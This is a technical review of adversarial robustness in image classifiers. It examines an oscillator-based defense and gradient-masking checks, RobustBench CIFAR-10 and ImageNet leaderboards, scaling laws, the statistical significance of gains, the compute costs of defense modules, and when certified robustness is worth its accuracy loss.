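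Fort also argued that some successful attacks fool people. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of possible classes. Most people chose the same wrong classes as the network, labelling a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. This is weak evidence because there were only two images and the choice of answers was restricted. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the changes in their own adversarial examples were clearly interpretable and others were not. Having people label a random sample of the attacked images without a short list would show how often the attacks fool people.

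### Oscillating neurons instead of adversarial training

A newer design is modelled on groups of neurons that fire in rhythm. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.6% under the randomized version of AutoAttack at epsilon 8/255. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 50.4%. Training used no adversarial examples. If the 76.6% figure were right, the design would slightly outperform MeanSparse, which reached 75.28% but needed an adversarially trained network and hundreds of times more computation.

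They call the method oscillatory predictive learning (OPL). It uses an existing type of network, AKOrN, in which each unit is an oscillator, a small arrow of length 1. In the main version the arrows have two dimensions, so each one is a direction on a circle. The network starts the arrows at random angles and lets them influence one another:

$$\dot x_k = \Omega_k x_k + \mathrm{Proj}_{x_k}\Big(y_k + \sum_j J_{kj}\,x_j\Big), \qquad \mathrm{Proj}_x(v) = v - \langle v, x\rangle\, x$$

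Here x_k is an arrow, Ω_k rotates it at a learned speed, y_k is a push that depends on the image, and J_kj is the learned strength with which arrow j pulls on arrow k. The projection removes the part of the pull that would only stretch the arrow. After each step, the network rescales every arrow to length 1.

For example, without the rotation and the image, suppose two arrows at 0° and 90° pull on each other with strength 0.5. After one step of size 1, they point to 27° and 63°, so the gap between them has shrunk from 90° to 37°. The main network runs three such steps in each of three blocks. After each block, a layer uses only the arrows' directions relative to one another, so rotating all of them by the same angle doesn't change its output.

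Habibi and colleagues argue that neighboring oscillators pull a disturbed one back into step. This should help when only a few units are disturbed, but an attacker changes thousands of pixels in a coordinated way, and the image acts on every oscillator at once.

Before learning the classes, the network also goes through a training stage without labels, in which it learns to predict the features of one altered version of a picture from another. This stage alone gave an ordinary ResNet-50 no robustness (0.2%). The oscillators alone reached 65.0% under attack, and the two together reached 76.6%.

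### A transfer attack beats AutoAttack

Habibi and colleagues report several checks for gradient masking on CIFAR-10, all at 8/255:

| Test | Oscillators alone | OPL |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.0% | 86.8% |
| AutoAttack for random networks, 20 draws | 65.0% | 76.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 draws | not reported | 76.1% |
| Square Attack | not reported | 81.8% |
| Examples transferred from a ResNet-50 | 67.1% | 70.6% |

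The transfer attack, made on a different network with no knowledge of OPL, lowered OPL's accuracy to 70.6%, six points below the 76.6% left by AutoAttack. This is the standard warning sign, and Habibi and colleagues say that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the accuracy further. The transfer attack was also stronger than 100-step PGD at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, leaving 78.5% accuracy compared with 82.1%. The best upper bound on robust accuracy in the paper is therefore 70.6%.

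OPL's drop is also suspiciously large. It lost 16 points on examples from a ResNet-50, which has a different design, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost only about one point on examples from a normally trained network of its own design. If the ResNet-50 was also trained normally, as seems likely, OPL is far more sensitive to common adversarial examples than a network with real robustness at 8/255 should be.

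The label-free training stage also helped less under the transfer attack. It added 3.5 points, compared with 11.7 under AutoAttack, and 1.8 of those 3.5 points match the rise in clean accuracy. Most of the gain under AutoAttack could come from making the gradient harder for attacks to use.

Habibi and colleagues are somewhat reassured that Square Attack did less damage than AutoAttack, as it should when gradients are informative. But random starting angles add noise to the network's response to each query, which weakens a query attack on any network, so this result can't outweigh the evidence from the transfer attack.

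### A narrow range of settings

OPL's robustness depends strongly on small details. With four-dimensional arrows instead of two-dimensional ones, clean accuracy rose to 92.1% and accuracy under attack fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two dimensions couple the oscillators so tightly that individual features can't follow the attacker's gradient, while four dimensions leave room for the adversarial change. Another explanation is that the attack mostly fails on the two-dimensional network because that network lacks the usable gradient the four-dimensional one provides.

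The paper's table of settings also lists two runs that look identical, with the same sizes, training lengths and loss weights. One kept 75.9% accuracy under attack and the other 30.1%. Either the table omits or misstates a setting, or training the same network twice can change the result by about 46 points. The main result looks steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five trained networks.

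The most useful of these runs switched off the random starting angles. The resulting deterministic network kept 76.8% accuracy under attack, about the same as the random one, so randomness is not what stops the gradient attacks. The deterministic network is also easier to evaluate, because there is no need to average over random draws and query attacks work as intended. An easy first test would be to run all four AutoAttack attacks on it, with many more queries than usual for Square Attack.

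Transfer attacks from better source networks should come next. The four-dimensional version of the network has nearly the same design but no robustness, so PGD works on it and its adversarial examples may transfer well. An adversarially trained network is another good source.

The evaluator should also raise epsilon, because all of the per-pixel tests used 8/255 and none checked whether accuracy falls to 10% or below at 0.5, as it must for a deterministic ten-class network. Zimmermann and colleagues' test with a replaced last layer would suit OPL too, since it would show directly whether PGD can find adversarial examples through nine rounds of oscillation. All the figures for OPL come from its designers. They trained no version on adversarial examples, so it is not yet known whether oscillators would add anything to adversarial training.

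## Deciding whether a surviving gain justifies the module

A module can pass every check and still be a poor use of computing time. Someone who already has an adversarially trained network could instead train a larger one, or train the same one on more images. Those changes account for most of the recent progress on the standard benchmarks, and they leave the gradient intact, so one can test the resulting network with ordinary attacks.

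### The leading models in 2026

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by their best known robust accuracy, the lowest accuracy measured under any listed attack. These are its first seven entries at epsilon 8/255. The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width.

| Model | Added defense | Generated training images | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | None | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
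| The same network with MeanSparse | Thresholding | 300 million | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | None | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | None (redesigned architecture) | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| MixedNUTS | Second, non-robust classifier | 50 million | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
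| RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | Thresholding | 50 million | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the first and third networks in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The first was still at the top of the leaderboard in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). In July, Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

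MeanSparse is the only thresholding module near the top, and its gain disappears under BPDA. A gradient attack with BPDA left the leading network 0.6 points below its accuracy without the module, and the RaWideResNet 2.1 points below. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists 42.25% with MeanSparse and 42.66% without it.

This changes which model ranks first. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone, and MeanSparse comes first on all four of the leaderboard tests he covers. On one of them, ImageNet at epsilon 4/255, a Swin-L (a type of vision transformer) scores 62.12% with MeanSparse, a gain of 2.56 points. BPDA lowered the scores of the three CIFAR models by 2.2 to 3.1 points, and a similar loss on ImageNet would cancel most or all of that gain.

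The best reported ImageNet result uses no defense module. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a plain vision transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images. It kept 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, which they report as 11.4 points above the previous record. Bunzel's leaderboard ranking doesn't include this result. To reduce computation, they trained first on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a trial on a smaller network, using small images in the first stage cut computation by 75% and lowered accuracy under PGD by 2.0 points.

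### What size and data add

Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the loss:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and E is the loss that remains however large the network and training set become. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so the formula gives the best way to divide a computing budget between network size and data. With good generated images, the best use of a doubled budget is to make both the network and the training set about 1.4 times as large. With poor images, the best split in one of the fits was a network 1.7 times as large and a training set only 1.2 times as large.

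For the computing budget of the earlier record holder, the 267-million-parameter WideResNet-70-16, the formula recommended a smaller network and more images. The resulting WideResNet-82-8 has 79 million parameters, so the same budget covers about 3.4 times as many images. It scored 0.9 points higher and needs less than a third of the computation per prediction.

Pairs of RobustBench entries show the size of other changes. All the figures are best known accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

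| Change | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10, 1 million generated images | 56.66% | 60.73% | +4.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16, 1 million generated images | 60.73% | 64.20% | +3.5 |
| WideResNet-34-20 to WideResNet-70-16, no extra images | 56.82% | 57.14% | +0.3 |
| Extra images for a WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% | +8.7 |
| WideResNet-70-16 to RaWideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 71.07% | +0.4 |
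| SODEF added to a WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 64.20% | −2.4 |

Increasing size added little without more images. SODEF, the neural ODE with a resting point for each class, seemed to gain 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples transferred from its underlying network lowered its accuracy to 64.20%.

The modules that improved accuracy under AutoAttack were tested on weak baselines. A3 and FSR brought an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to only 47.3% and 45.9%. RobustBench lists an ordinary ResNet-18 at 52.48% with better data augmentation and no extra images, and another at 55.54% with 10 million generated images. A module might still add a few points to those stronger networks, but its designer has to show that it does. Feature denoising gained about three points, which was also close to the gain from a deeper plain network.

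Architectural changes can be worthwhile when they leave the gradient usable. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) reports 63.7% accuracy under AutoAttack from redesigned residual blocks, using 500,000 extra images and half as many parameters as comparable networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) combines a new convolutional first stage with a better training scheme and reports gains over earlier work of 5.8 points for small models and 2.8 for large ones.

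Scaling also has a limit, since the formula predicts that accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network and judged many differently from the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label about 90% of all the attacked test images correctly. They classed 727 of the images that fooled the network as invalid, meaning that the altered image no longer clearly shows its original class, so about 7 of the 26 points that the network loses may be out of reach for any defense.

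The study is small but useful for judging claims. A network that scores above 90% at 8/255, as one of Boytsov and colleagues' masked ensembles did, is more likely to have interfered with the attack than to have outperformed people. The limit is also the best argument for more research on modules. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress needs better training algorithms and architectures, because scaling alone takes too much compute.

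### How large a gain has to be

A test set is a sample, so every accuracy figure has a sampling error. With 10,000 images and 60% robust accuracy, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0049$$

or about 0.5 points. If two networks make independent errors, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times larger, about 0.7 points. A 1-point difference is then only 1.4 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time between two equally robust networks.

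Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the network with the module survives 800 images that the baseline fails, and fails 700 that the baseline survives. The difference is 100 images, or 1 point, with a standard error of about √1,500 = 39 images, or 0.39 points. The gap is 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of test images.

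The networks may still differ because training is random. Starting from different random weights gives a different network each time, and comparing one run of each design can't separate this effect from the module's. If s is the standard deviation between training runs and k is the number of runs of each design, the standard error of the average gain is roughly

$$\sqrt{0.39^2 + \frac{2s^2}{k}}$$

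Leaderboards list one network per entry, so they can't be used to estimate s, the spread between training runs. Habibi and colleagues measured a spread of 0.8 points across five of their oscillator networks, which had no adversarial training. At that spread, each design would need about 13 runs for a 1-point gain to be two standard errors from zero. At a spread of 0.3 points, two runs of each would be enough. An evaluator should therefore retrain the baseline a few times before deciding how many runs the comparison needs.

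Picking the best of many versions also inflates the measured gain. If a designer tests ten variants of a useless module, each with a standard error of 0.5 points, the best one will show a gain of about 0.8 points on average. The designer should choose the variant on separate validation images and then report its accuracy on the test set.

A gain measured with a smaller test must be larger to be convincing. Wang and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points at 71% accuracy. That error is small compared with a gain of 11.4 points but would matter for a gain of one point. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and only three attacks to save computation, and its figures are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. That difference is as large as many claimed gains, so both networks in a comparison need the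 same test.

### What the module costs

The fair comparison is between a network with the module and a plain network that uses the same amount of computation. Some of the costs are easy to overlook:

- **Extra layers.** FSR adds 12% to the parameters of a ResNet-18. Random modules often add few parameters, but they have other costs.
- **Repeated passes.** Adv-BNN needs 10 to 20 passes per prediction, and stochastic activation pruning about 100. By Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate that computation is proportional to size, 100 passes through their smallest network (6 million parameters) take about twice as much as one pass through their largest (316 million).
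- **Solver steps.** Yan and colleagues' neural ODE ran its block ten times per prediction, and Yang, Pang and Liu's equilibrium model needed more than twice the usual solver iterations before its exact gradient was usable.
- **A more expensive training attack.** Ten-step PGD already makes a training step about nine times as expensive as ordinary training. Averaging ten random draws at each PGD step raises the number of gradient computations from 11 to 101, or roughly nine times more again. The plain network could train on about nine times as many images for the same computation.
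- **Harder evaluation.** The attack that broke k-winners-take-all needed about two million evaluations per image. RobustBench excludes networks with random predictions or an optimization loop unless they come with a proof, because such designs often only hinder gradient attacks. Their designers lose the easiest way to compare them with others.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that halving a network's size and training it on more images keeps the same expected loss with about 10% more training computation. When prediction time is the main concern, this option takes less computation than most modules.

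Clean accuracy belongs in the comparison too. Bunzel estimates that adversarially trained models on RobustBench are on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. An added component can be useful if it recovers some of this loss. MixedNUTS combines a robust WideResNet-70-16 with a more accurate, non-robust ResNet-152. Compared with the listed WideResNet-70-16 that also used 50 million generated images, it has 1.9 points more clean accuracy and 1.0 point less robust accuracy. It therefore classifies more inputs correctly if fewer than about two thirds of them are adversarial, as in most applications.

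### When to adopt a module, and when to pay for a proof

Someone choosing where to spend the next unit of computation should first improve the training recipe, then add good generated images, and then increase the network's size and the number of images together. A module is worth adopting after that if its designer, or preferably someone else, can show four things:

1. The gain remains under AutoAttack, an attack written for the module, and adversarial examples transferred from the same network without it.
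2. The baseline is a well-trained network that used as much computation, both in training and per prediction.
3. The average gain over several training runs is at least twice its standard error, and clean accuracy has not fallen by enough to explain it.
4. The gain is larger than the one from spending the module's extra computation on size and data.

A gain of less than a point will rarely be worth the effort of checking all this. A module that adds three points to a strong baseline and needs little extra compute would be worth it, since moving from the WideResNet-70-16 to the current record holder also added three points but took a larger computing budget.

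A proof removes the first requirement, but at a large loss of accuracy. The one certified network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has 44.73% clean accuracy and a guaranteed robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, while the strongest listed attack leaves it with 32.64%. The leading plain network has 73.71% robust accuracy without a guarantee. If a future attack either reduces that 73.71% to zero or leaves it unchanged, the certified network has higher expected robust accuracy only if the chance of a reduction to zero is above 56%.

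The record of plain adversarial training suggests a much lower chance. Among the CIFAR-10 entries without an added defense, further attacks have lowered the AutoAttack figure by at most 0.13 points, although most of those networks have probably been tested with few attacks beyond AutoAttack. Randomized smoothing loses less clean accuracy than the certified network, but its guarantees cover smaller changes to the input.

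A proof of robustness is worth the lost accuracy when one successful attack would do more harm than many ordinary mistakes, and when the attacker is limited to the changes that the proof covers. It also helps if a person can handle the inputs that the method can't certify. A certificate guarantees only that the label won't change within epsilon, so the system still needs a way to catch labels that were wrong from the start. If these conditions don't hold, a well-trained plain network is the better choice.
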